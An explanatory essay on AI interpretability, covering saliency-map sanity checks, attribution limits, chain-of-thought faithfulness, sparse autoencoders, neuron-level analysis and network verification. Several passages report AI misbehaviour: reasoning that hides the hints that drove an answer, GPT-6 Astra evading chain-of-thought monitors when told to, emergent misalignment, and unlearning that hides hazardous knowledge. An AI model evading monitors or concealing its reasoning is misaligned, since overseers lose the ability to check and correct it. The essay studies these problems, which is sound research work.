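A program could draw the outline of a bird in a photograph without using the network at all, so a saliency map that picks out the bird can look convincing without depending on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this dependence by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change as the weights are replaced.

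Maps from guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values at each ReLU, did not change however many layers the researchers randomised. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which needs neither a network nor training data. Plain gradients passed the test, as did Grad-CAM, which uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of the values changed almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the bird stayed visible in the map, so someone judging by eye could have mistaken it for a real explanation.

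Another test used networks trained on shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training examples but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits.

Later work questioned how much these checks prove. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. When images contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) showed that uninformative maps can easily score well on the randomisation test. It also found that strongly active parts of the lower layers tend to keep contributing strongly to the output after the layers above them are randomised, so even a good map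 should change only partly.

These replies are good reasons not to rank methods by the randomisation test, but they don't justify judging a map by whether it looks right. If a picture has one obvious object, the map will look plausible whether it comes from a trained network, a random one or an edge detector.

### Searching for an unknown shortcut

The wolf example suggests that explanations can expose shortcuts, but snow is a shortcut people notice easily. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to rely on artificial cues in x-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. The cue was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and it appeared with only one label. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to other images made the network switch to that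 label more than 85% of the time.

When an image contained the tag, saliency maps usually highlighted it for faulty networks, but they also tended to highlight it for sound networks that ignored the tag. For hand x-rays, the researchers compared the maps with an ideal map that marked only the tag. On a scale where 1 means identical, maps from faulty networks scored between 0.65 and 0.81, and maps from sound networks between 0.46 and 0.61. When the images didn't contain the tag, the maps gave no clear sign of a fault. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

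The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They warned only some of the participants about possible false cues. Besides saliency maps from SmoothGrad, they tested a method that measures how much the output depends on a concept the user has chosen, such as stripes, and one that lists the most influential training examples. The median ratings for the faulty classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), were:

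| Explanation | People not warned | People warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 |
| Chosen concepts | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people a little more cautious, but only those who knew what to look for and could test for it rejected the faulty classifier. This seriously limits how useful explanations are, because a developer who already suspects a shortcut can usually test for it directly, as Zech and colleagues did with the pneumonia network.

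Other researchers are more optimistic. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed a different measure for comparing types of explanation and argued that some may detect unknown cues. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) describes a network trained to classify emotions in speech, using data in which the researchers had planted coughs as a false cue. The explanations located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92. A developer who didn't know about the coughs could probably have discovered them by listening to the highlighted moments, although the researchers did not test this with people. The explanations for a network trained on clean data also gave the cough some importance. This may accurately reflect how that network behaved, since it had probably encountered very few coughs, but it means a highlighted cough doesn't prove that a network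 learned a shortcut.

### When an attribution is no better than a guess

Methods such as SHAP produce an *attribution*, a number for each input. People often use these numbers to predict what would happen if an input changed. In one study of clinical trials, researchers concluded that admission rules with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the measured benefit of the treatment. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such conclusions may be no better than guessing.

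Their theorem covers methods that are *complete* and *linear*. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline. Linearity means that if a model merely adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem also makes two assumptions:

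- The baseline includes values outside the small range of changes that the user is asking about.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question within that range with simple straight-line pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this.

The user wants to decide between two possible behaviours near a given input, such as whether the output rises or falls as income rises. Sensitivity is the rate at which the user's rule correctly detects one behaviour, and specificity is the rate at which it correctly detects the other, each in the worst case over all possible models. For any rule that relies only on the attribution,

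sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 without looking at the attribution.

Two models can give an input the same attribution even though a small increase in that input has opposite effects on their outputs. If a model has only one input, x, completeness requires the attribution to equal the output at x minus the average output over the baseline. Suppose two models both output 0 at x = 0, but one is rising there and the other is falling. We can adjust their outputs where x is far from 0 so that both average −1 over the baseline. Both attributions at x = 0 are then 0 − (−1) = 1.

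Real networks may not resemble these worst cases, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tested whether attributions could show in which direction to change an input, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, probably because they describe the model near the given input, but no method did well on images.

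Enouen and Liu reply that these tests require a single Shapley value to describe a whole neighbourhood, and that the same questions become easy if the user calculates Shapley values over a range of inputs. In the loan example with the second baseline, the value for job years is −1.5 at three years and 0 at four, so an extra year helps. The reply is correct, but the applicant could learn this more simply by running the model with y = 4, which raises the score from 8 to 10.

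Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this more direct approach, which can require many model runs. They consider a watermark of ten pixels and a model whose output cannot change faster than its input. About 20,000 runs are enough to test whether small changes to those pixels matter, with a detection rate of more than 90% and no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that may change together.

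*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) extended the criticism to gradients. The paper starts with the set of all functions that a model might be computing, given its output for one input. An explanation rules out some of these functions, and the paper defines it as informative only if the remaining set is less complex than the original, meaning roughly that it is less able to fit random noise. By this standard, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any smooth function, and SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree.

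The absolute-value network trained on positive numbers has a gradient of 1 at 2, as the correct network does, so the gradient there cannot reveal a failure at −2. Günther and colleagues claim that, without extra assumptions, such explanations provide no tangible information. That claim depends on their demanding definition of tangible information, since even a single gradient rules out every function with a different slope at that point. But the definition suits someone who wants to foresee failures and so needs to know about inputs other than the one explained.

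They also show that gradients become informative if the developer can guarantee that the model's slopes and curvature are small, and that SHAP becomes informative for shallow decision trees. Alternatively, the developer could guarantee that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input. Günther and colleagues doubt that current explanations without such guarantees could satisfy Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to an explanation.

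### Models that people can read from the start

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged developers to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. An explanation that always matched the network would be a readable model that could replace it. Any other explanation is sometimes wrong, and the person relying on it usually can't tell when. Rudin also disputed the common belief that interpretable models must be less accurate.

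One interpretable design is the *generalised additive model*, which adds up a separate function of each input. A person can plot each function and read off its contribution. The design can't represent the term xy in the loan formula, but developers can add functions of two or three inputs, and those with two are still easy to display as a heat map. Enouen and Liu compared additive models with ordinary neural networks:

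| Task | Neural network | Additive, single inputs | Additive, small groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly bicycle demand (error) | 6.59% | 17.4% | 6.23% |
| Tree species from land data (accuracy) | 80.4% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Bird species from photographs (accuracy) | 65.0% | 33.2% | 46.8% |

On the two tabular tasks, the additive models did slightly better than the networks once they could use small groups of inputs. The bicycle model needed these groups because the effect of the hour differs between working days and other days. On photographs, the additive model was 18 points less accurate even when it could combine patches in three-by-three blocks. A better additive design might narrow that gap. For now, Rudin's case is strong for tabular data, such as loan applications and many medical records, and much weaker for images.

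Enouen and Liu also use additive models to check SHAP. They prove that Shapley values can fully describe a model only if its inputs do not interact, and suggest trusting SHAP where an additive model of single inputs matches the network's accuracy. SHAP is therefore most trustworthy where a developer could have used a readable model instead.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) applies a similar argument to language models. Standard training rewards only good predictions, so nothing ensures that the model's output depends on quantities a person can read. Explanations made after training may still succeed, but they aren't guaranteed to. The paper also warns that equally good models can have different explanations, so even a faithful explanation can be arbitrary. Readable models seem to have this problem too, because a bank could choose between two that are equally accurate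 but refuse different applicants.

### A language model's written reasoning

Language models can also generate explanations of their answers in words. Many now write a *chain of thought*, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) calls this text faithful to the extent that its steps match the process that produces the answer. Nothing guarantees that the text is faithful, because the model generates it in the same way as any other text.

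*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes two early tests from 2023. Turpin and colleagues showed that models could base an answer on a superficial cue in the question and then write a justification that did not mention the cue. Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them, and found that models could still reach the correct answer, so the written steps could not have been essential in those cases.

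In 2025, Anthropic tested whether newer models explain their answers faithfully. Researchers asked each question twice, once with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. If the model switched to C, the hint very probably influenced it, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, two models trained to reason at length, mentioned it in fewer than half of these cases.

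Unfaithful reasoning also appears without planted hints. A model may answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and "yes" again when the question is reversed, giving different reasons each time. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* found that models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful, but not entirely faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that an earlier comparison, which tested only one kind of hint, also found three such models substantially more faithful than models without this training.

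Even imperfect explanations may help people anticipate what a model will do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answers to related questions. But there were clear exceptions. For example, in a dilemma about a vehicle, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving, then violated this principle in a related case.

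Explanations can also mislead the people who read them. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), the more convincing the explanations were, the worse participants became at noticing wrong answers. Participants gave the highest ratings to explanations that a model had generated independently of the original reasoning. They found chains of thought helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in only 56.5% of responses, the lowest rate of any type of explanation. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) notes that earlier studies disagree about whether incorrect explanations raise or lower trust. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) found that, when people judged whether a review was favourable, most explanations added almost nothing useful to what they could work out themselves.

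AI companies nevertheless rely on written reasoning to supervise their models. They are mainly concerned with *monitorability*, how well a person or another program can detect misbehaviour by reading the text. A chain of thought can contain only true steps and still be hard to monitor if it leaves out an important one. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it began releasing in September 2026, showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models.

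OpenAI concluded that models of this class could evade its monitors, but its evidence comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade them. OpenAI found no sign of the model hiding its reasoning inside unrelated text, which suggests that evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also reported that Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions.

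Astra is a *looped Transformer*, which can pass information through the same layers repeatedly before it produces a word. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further. If a model did most of its work between words, its overseers would have little to examine except its internal activity.

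## Reading the internal computation

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* study a network's weights and internal activity to work out what procedure it carries out. They have much better access to their subject than biologists have to a brain, because they can record every neuron at once, switch any neuron on or off, and run the network on any input. OpenAI found its circuit for closing quotation marks in a model with unusually few connections. In ordinary networks, researchers first have to decide which units to study, and by 2023 much of the field had given up on single neurons, the obvious choice.

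### A neuron for cats and cars

InceptionV1 is an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. One of its neurons, 4e:55, responds strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues presented it in 2020 as a typical *polysemantic neuron*, meaning one that responds to things that look unrelated to people. Language models have such neurons too. Researchers at Anthropic found one in a small model that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

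Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, make a network hard to read. Neuron 4e:55, for example, responds to both cats and cars, so an observer who sees that it is active can't tell which the network has detected. An engineer who switches it off to study how the network recognises cats will also disturb how it recognises cars.

### Three features in two dimensions

According to the *superposition* hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has neurons by using the same neurons for unrelated features. Each feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular pattern of activity across many neurons.

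Suppose a layer has only two neurons, whose outputs can be positive or negative, but the network needs to record three features, A, B and C. It can give them three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

If A and B are both present, the layer's activity is the sum of their directions, (0.5, 0.87). A later neuron reads a feature by multiplying each number in the activity by the matching number in the feature's direction and adding the results. A ReLU then turns negative readings into zero.

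| Features present | Activity | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings are perfect when one feature is present. With two, the features interfere and each reads at half its true strength. With all three, they cancel out. Both neurons are polysemantic, since the first responds to all three features and the second to B and C.

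Sharing neurons helps when features are rare. If each feature appears independently in 1% of inputs, two or more appear together in only about 3 inputs out of 10,000. A network with one neuron for A and the other for B would miss C whenever it appeared, in 100 inputs out of 10,000. If each feature appeared in half of all inputs, two or more would appear together half the time, and the advantage would disappear.

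Small ReLU networks do learn arrangements like this. Experimenters have found features arranged in opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra, and have seen the networks switch fairly suddenly to sharing as features become rarer. It is much less clear how far these results carry over to large networks.

### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is correct, researchers should look for directions instead of neurons, but they don't know the directions in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that tries to find them. Researchers run the original network on a large amount of text and record the activity x of one layer each time. They then train the autoencoder to rebuild x in two steps:

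f = ReLU(Wx + b)

rebuilt x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + c

The first step turns the activity into a list of strengths, f, which is usually much longer than x. The second adds up a set of directions, d₁ to dₙ, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant c. Gradient descent adjusts W, b, c and the directions to reduce

(squared distance between x and rebuilt x) + λ × (sum of the strengths)

The last term penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once, so most strengths are zero for any given input. λ sets the weight of the penalty. Researchers usually fix the length of each direction at 1, because gradient descent could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

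For the three-feature layer, a successful autoencoder would learn the directions of A, B and C, and turn the activity (1, 0) into the list (1, 0, 0). It does not name the features, so a person, or more often another language model, looks at the texts that activate each feature most strongly and writes a description. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used this method to extract many interpretable features, including one that seemed to represent God, from a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons.

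### What the reconstruction loses

Researchers can check an autoencoder by replacing the original network's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The network then usually performs worse.

The penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of features. Suppose the true strength of a feature is 1 and λ is 0.2. The autoencoder minimises (1 − f)² + 0.2f, which is lowest at f = 0.9, so its estimate is 10% too low. Later designs reduce this shrinkage. Interference also causes errors. When A and B are both present, an autoencoder that estimates each at half strength rebuilds (0.5, 0.87) as (0.25, 0.43). Any feature that the autoencoder never learned is missing from the result.

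Developers often summarise the damage as *loss recovered*. They measure the network's loss with the real activity, with the rebuilt activity, and with the activity set to zero. If these losses are 2, 2.5 and 12, the autoencoder has recovered 9.5 of the 10 points, or 95%. The remaining increase of 0.5 still means that the probability the model gives to the correct next word typically falls by 39%. Bushnaq, in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, considers the measure misleading because readers can't judge the reconstruction from it unless they also know the original model's loss and the zero baseline. He adds that an autoencoder might capture only half of a model's features, or even a tenth, and still increase the loss only slightly. OpenAI gave a more informative figure in 2024, when it found that GPT-4 with rebuilt activity performed about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

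Descriptions of features can score well even when the network has learned nothing. To score a description automatically, researchers give it to a language model, which predicts where the feature will be active, and compare the predictions with the real activity. In 2025 researchers trained autoencoders on language models with random weights, and the scores were often similar to those for trained models. One possible explanation is that text already contains many sparse patterns, such as particular words, and a random network largely preserves them. Another is that random networks create or amplify such patterns themselves.

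A good score therefore shows that a description fits a feature, but not that the network learned the feature or uses it. Saliency maps had the same weakness, since they outlined a bird even for networks with random weights. To find out whether a network uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and see what happens to the output.

By 2025 much of the early enthusiasm had faded. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that teams mapping the same model found different features. A feature thought to represent God might also respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no obvious connection to religion. Using features for practical tasks, such as detecting lies, generally worked no better than simpler methods.

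### How a model comes to say "I can't answer"

A list of features does not show how they work together. In 2025 Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published a method for tracing circuits in ordinary language models. They trained a sparse network, similar to an autoencoder, to imitate the calculations between a model's layers. For a given prompt, they then calculated how much each active feature raised or lowered each later one. They showed the results in an *attribution graph*, a diagram linking the words of the prompt to the answer through intermediate features.

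The graphs leave a lot out. Error terms stand in for activity that the sparse network did not reproduce. The graphs also take as given how the model moves information between words, a step called attention. Anthropic's researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

One of the successes was an explanation of how Claude 3.5 Haiku handles uncertainty. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answered basketball. When they asked about "Michael Batkin", a name they had made up, it declined to answer. A group of "can't answer" features was active by default whenever a user asked the assistant a question. Jordan's familiar name activated "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" group and let the model reply. Batkin's name did not activate the "known answer" features enough to prevent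 a refusal. The researchers had expected to find a mechanism that detects missing knowledge and then triggers a refusal.

The researchers tested this account by changing the features while the model was running. When they activated the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, or suppressed the "can't answer" ones, the model fairly consistently answered that he plays chess. This is much stronger evidence than the graph alone because it shows that changing these features is enough to turn a refusal into a made-up answer.

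The circuit may also explain how some hallucinations arise without anyone interfering. The researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known computer scientist, and it named a famous paper that he did not write. They think his name was familiar enough to switch off the refusal, although the model could not recall any of his papers. If so, the circuit responds to whether a name is familiar, which is only a rough guide to whether the model knows the fact requested. The model could make the same kind of error when asked for the birthday of a fairly well-known composer.

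Developers could not detect every hallucination by reading this circuit. A monitor that looked for active "can't answer" features would miss cases like Karpathy's, in which those features are switched off. To catch these cases, it would need to check separately whether the model had retrieved the particular fact. The experiments covered one model and a few kinds of question, so they don't show what share of hallucinations the circuit causes.

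### Features behind emergent misalignment

Training on bad advice or insecure code can make models give malicious answers on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied this by training a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's internal activity and using it to compare the model before and after harmful fine-tuning. Several features that had become more active seemed to represent kinds of character, or *personas*. The most influential, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responded most strongly to text quoting morally questionable characters.

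When they added the feature's direction to the activity of the original GPT-4o, the model gave misaligned answers, even though it had never received the harmful training. Subtracting the direction from misaligned models made their answers less misaligned. So the feature influences the behaviour and doesn't just occur alongside it.

This helps to explain why training on a narrow subject has such broad effects. GPT-4o had apparently learned to represent disreputable characters from its original training text. Raising the activity of that representation makes bad car advice more likely, along with many other kinds of bad answer. The representation can also serve as a warning. In some of OpenAI's experiments, its activity had risen when only 5% of the training data was incorrect, though the usual tests of behaviour found no misalignment at that level.

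The warning depends on first finding the right feature. Wang and colleagues found it by comparing models they already knew to be misaligned, and they could then monitor it in new models. A fault that worked through other features might not affect this one.

### "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

These results all rely on a second network to translate the first. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers who had presented the cat-and-car neuron as polysemantic, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this translation was mostly unnecessary. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and published it through Goodfire, the AI start-up where he works.

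He now thinks that neuron 4e:55 responds to a V shape, which appears in both the pointed face of a cat and the front of a car seen at an angle. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. With enough ingenuity, a person can find something in common between almost any two objects, so a description is more credible when it also fits images that nobody used to come up with it.

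A 30 October revision made the claim more modest. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the revision clarified that the neuron does detect cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share.

Cammarata makes a similar case about the circuit that first suggested superposition, in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. He and Olah had assumed that later neurons recovered the car feature from this combination, but he now reports that none do. Spreading a feature this way serves no purpose if the network never recovers it. He also knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

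He then retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with newer design changes that help deep layers learn. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but he counts 99% to 100% in the new version. He repeated this with networks across a 300-fold range of sizes. If lack of room forced networks to mix unrelated features, the small ones should have mixed them most. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. This is probably his best evidence against superposition in image networks of this type, though it depends on his own judgement of which neurons are interpretable.

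He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron gains new uses during training that develop from its earlier ones. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well call it polysemantic.

### From 1.7% to 90%

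Cammarata's most widely repeated figures come from a preliminary audit of Alibaba's language model Qwen3-32B. The model's neurons can be active in a positive or a negative direction, and he calls each direction a *pole*. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

In 2023 a project that he started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Many readers put the two figures together as a jump from 1.7% to 90%. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, who considers the essay important, objects that this is not a like-for-like comparison. The two studies used different models, counted different units and applied different standards. A later check on the 2023 model removes one of these differences:

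| | OpenAI project, 2023 | New check, 2026 | Qwen audit, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| What was counted | All 307,200 neurons | Random sample of 500 neurons | Poles of neurons |
| Standard | Interpretable by an automated score | One main meaning | One main job |
| Result | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

The middle column, which Hindustan Times reports, shows that the difference between models accounts for only part of the gap, because the result still rises from 1.7% to about 70% with the same network. Some of that increase reflects better tools, since Cammarata now works with modern AI systems. Some of it comes from the change of standard, since a neuron can have one main meaning and still be active in many places that a short description would not predict. Nobody has published a figure that separates the two effects.

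Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on where he sets the thresholds. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines, which a strict threshold might count as several jobs rather than one. Some of the extra jobs were also errors produced by his tools. The *Titanic* neuron often becomes active just before the word "boat", but his tool missed this because it checked only earlier words.

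### Objections

IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic. This definition is central to the dispute. If "V shape" counts as one meaning, and "iy" and "do it yourself" count as one meaning because they share a history, far fewer neurons will qualify as polysemantic than if a meaning must be a category that an ordinary observer would recognise.

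Cammarata would reply that the observer's categories are the wrong standard. He argues that the important question is why things share a neuron. Superposition predicts that the groupings are arbitrary, so knowing one of a neuron's uses gives no clue to the others. If the uses are related, as recursive generalization predicts, an investigator who knows one can use it to guide the search for the rest. The two sides can therefore agree that a neuron has three uses and still disagree about whether those uses are related.

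Other critics doubt that much would follow even if he were right. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the leading models. His figure doesn't directly contradict Cammarata's 90%, because describing what activates a neuron is a small part of explaining how the network uses it.

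### The technical papers

On 10 November 2026, Goodfire published the technical paper that the essay had promised. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studies another Alibaba model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is a *mixture of experts*, meaning that it uses only some of its parts for each word. The paper tests three ways neurons might have turned out to be unreadable.

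First, when the researchers removed the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activity in the model's expert layers on every run, the loss rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that a neuron's weak activity matters less than its strong activity, so a description of the strong cases probably covers most of what the neuron does.

Second, neurons might have too many roles to list. The researchers identified each neuron's roles by tracing which earlier neurons activated it and which later ones used its output. Most neurons had only one role, or one that mattered far more than the others, but some were polysemantic, meaning they had several important roles. This conclusion is more cautious than the essay's title suggests.

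Third, descriptions might be too vague to predict anything. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description, which other tests then put to use:

- A model that read the description could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, when the alternative was random text.
- Removing a neuron makes the model's predictions worse. Replacing its strong activity with activity simulated from the description repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.
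- Agents used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% comes from an easy test, because the comparison passages are random text. If a neuron responds to Colorado, nearly any description that mentions Colorado will separate its passages from random ones. A harder test would compare them with passages about Utah. The 73% is more informative, because the simulated activity has to be accurate for each word and useful to the rest of the model. Still, about a quarter of the repairable damage remained, even in the range where the descriptions work best.

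In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do, and they used neurons directly to trace circuits. If this holds generally, researchers could avoid the errors of rebuilding the activity with a second network.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, suggest that earlier work was wrong to focus on what activates a neuron instead of what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B makes the word "John" more likely both in a question about the fourth Gospel and in a question about password-cracking software, because the software is called John the Ripper. Judged only by what activates it, this neuron would look polysemantic, meaning that it represents unrelated concepts. In their samples,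 a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

Because the test concerns what a neuron adds at once, a neuron that added one concept in some contexts and an unrelated one in others would pass, although a reader would still need the context to know what it was doing. Shone and Dunlap's result is therefore compatible with neurons that have several roles, but it counts against the idea that a neuron's output is usually a mixture of unrelated concepts.

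### From the parts to the whole

If Cammarata is right, researchers will soon have a good description of nearly every neuron in a large model. Some practical benefits already seem within reach. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text. This generally worked better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Changing the neurons' activity steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods.

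They also studied models that developers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the training methods they examined seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. An ordinary test would have missed this, because such training lowers a model's score whether the knowledge is hidden or removed. Examining the neurons gave warning of the problem and helped to show how the methods hid the knowledge.

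Predicting what a whole model will do is harder, because its behaviour depends on how neurons combine. In Nanda's deliberately absurd example, a neuron for pointed objects forms part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. The number of combinations is a real obstacle. GPT-2 XL, tiny by current standards, has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and a behaviour may involve hundreds of neurons.

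Small gaps in understanding can also add up. If a task depends on 50 neurons and researchers have a 97% chance of understanding each one, independently of the others, they have only a 22% chance of understanding all 50. Cammarata expects the opposite. He compares a network to a jigsaw puzzle, in which each placed piece limits where the others can go, so the whole may be easier to understand than a chosen part. Both effects are plausible. Studying neighbouring neurons should help researchers correct a bad description, but nobody has yet shown that this happens fast enough to explain an entire large model, and Cammarata himself calls his strongest hopes highly speculative.

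Averages can hide the cases that matter most for safety. Suppose a model's loss is 2, so that an increase of 2.9% brings it to 2.058. That increase could come from every prediction getting slightly worse, or entirely from one word in a hundred. In the second case, the loss on those words rises by 5.8, and the model gives the correct word a probability about 330 times lower than before. The activity that Tigges and colleagues could remove with little effect on the average loss might therefore still be essential on rare inputs.

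A description of a neuron can fail in the same way. Tigges and colleagues discuss a neuron for Colorado that has a second, rare role connected with tornadoes. Someone who knew only about the Colorado role would predict the neuron's activity correctly nearly all the time, but would be wrong in the tornado cases, which had hardly come up before. The agents wrote text that activated a neuron more strongly than any known passage, which shows that a description can hold beyond the examples it was based on. But they wrote that text to fit the description. To predict how a model will behave after a distribution shift, researchers would also need to know what else activates the neuron, and no collection of passages can establish that.

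## Proving limits on a network's output

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has collected or thought of. There are infinitely many numbers between −1 and 1, so no one could test the absolute-value network on all of them, but a little algebra shows its output for each one. A certificate is a proof that the output stays within stated limits for every input in a stated set, such as between 0 and 1 for every x from −1 to 1.

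For an image classifier, the set might contain every picture whose pixel values each differ from those of a given photograph by at most 1/255, a single step of brightness. The limit might be that the logit for "cat" stays above all the others. Within that set, this certificate would rule out adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake. It would not show that the photograph is of a cat. The pneumonia network that used the hospital as a clue might well have received certificates for many x-rays, because tiny pixel changes don't necessarily hide where an x-ray was taken.

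Researchers call a program that looks for such proofs a *verifier*. A verifier is *sound* if it never certifies a false claim. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it settles every claim with a proof or a counterexample. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifiers for large networks are usually sound but incomplete, so they may fail to certify a true claim.

### Intervals and straight lines

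The simplest method, *interval arithmetic*, works out the smallest and largest value each neuron could have. If x is between −1 and 1, the plus neuron, relu(x), and the minus neuron, relu(−x), are each between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic puts their sum between 0 and 2.

The upper bound of 2 is correct, but the true maximum is 1. The plus neuron reaches 1 only when x is 1, and the minus neuron reaches 1 only when x is −1. The intervals show how large each neuron's value can be but not which inputs make it that large, so the sum combines two values that never occur together. In a deep network, each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide, and the excess usually grows from layer to layer.

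*Linear relaxation* keeps track of x by replacing each ReLU with straight lines that enclose it. When a ReLU's input z runs from −1 to 1, its graph starts at height 0, bends at z = 0 and ends at height 1. The straight line (z + 1)/2 joins the two ends and never falls below the graph. Applying it to both neurons gives

relu(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2

relu(−x) ≤ (−x + 1)/2

relu(x) + relu(−x) ≤ 1

The two x terms cancel in the sum, so the upper bound is 1, which is the true maximum.

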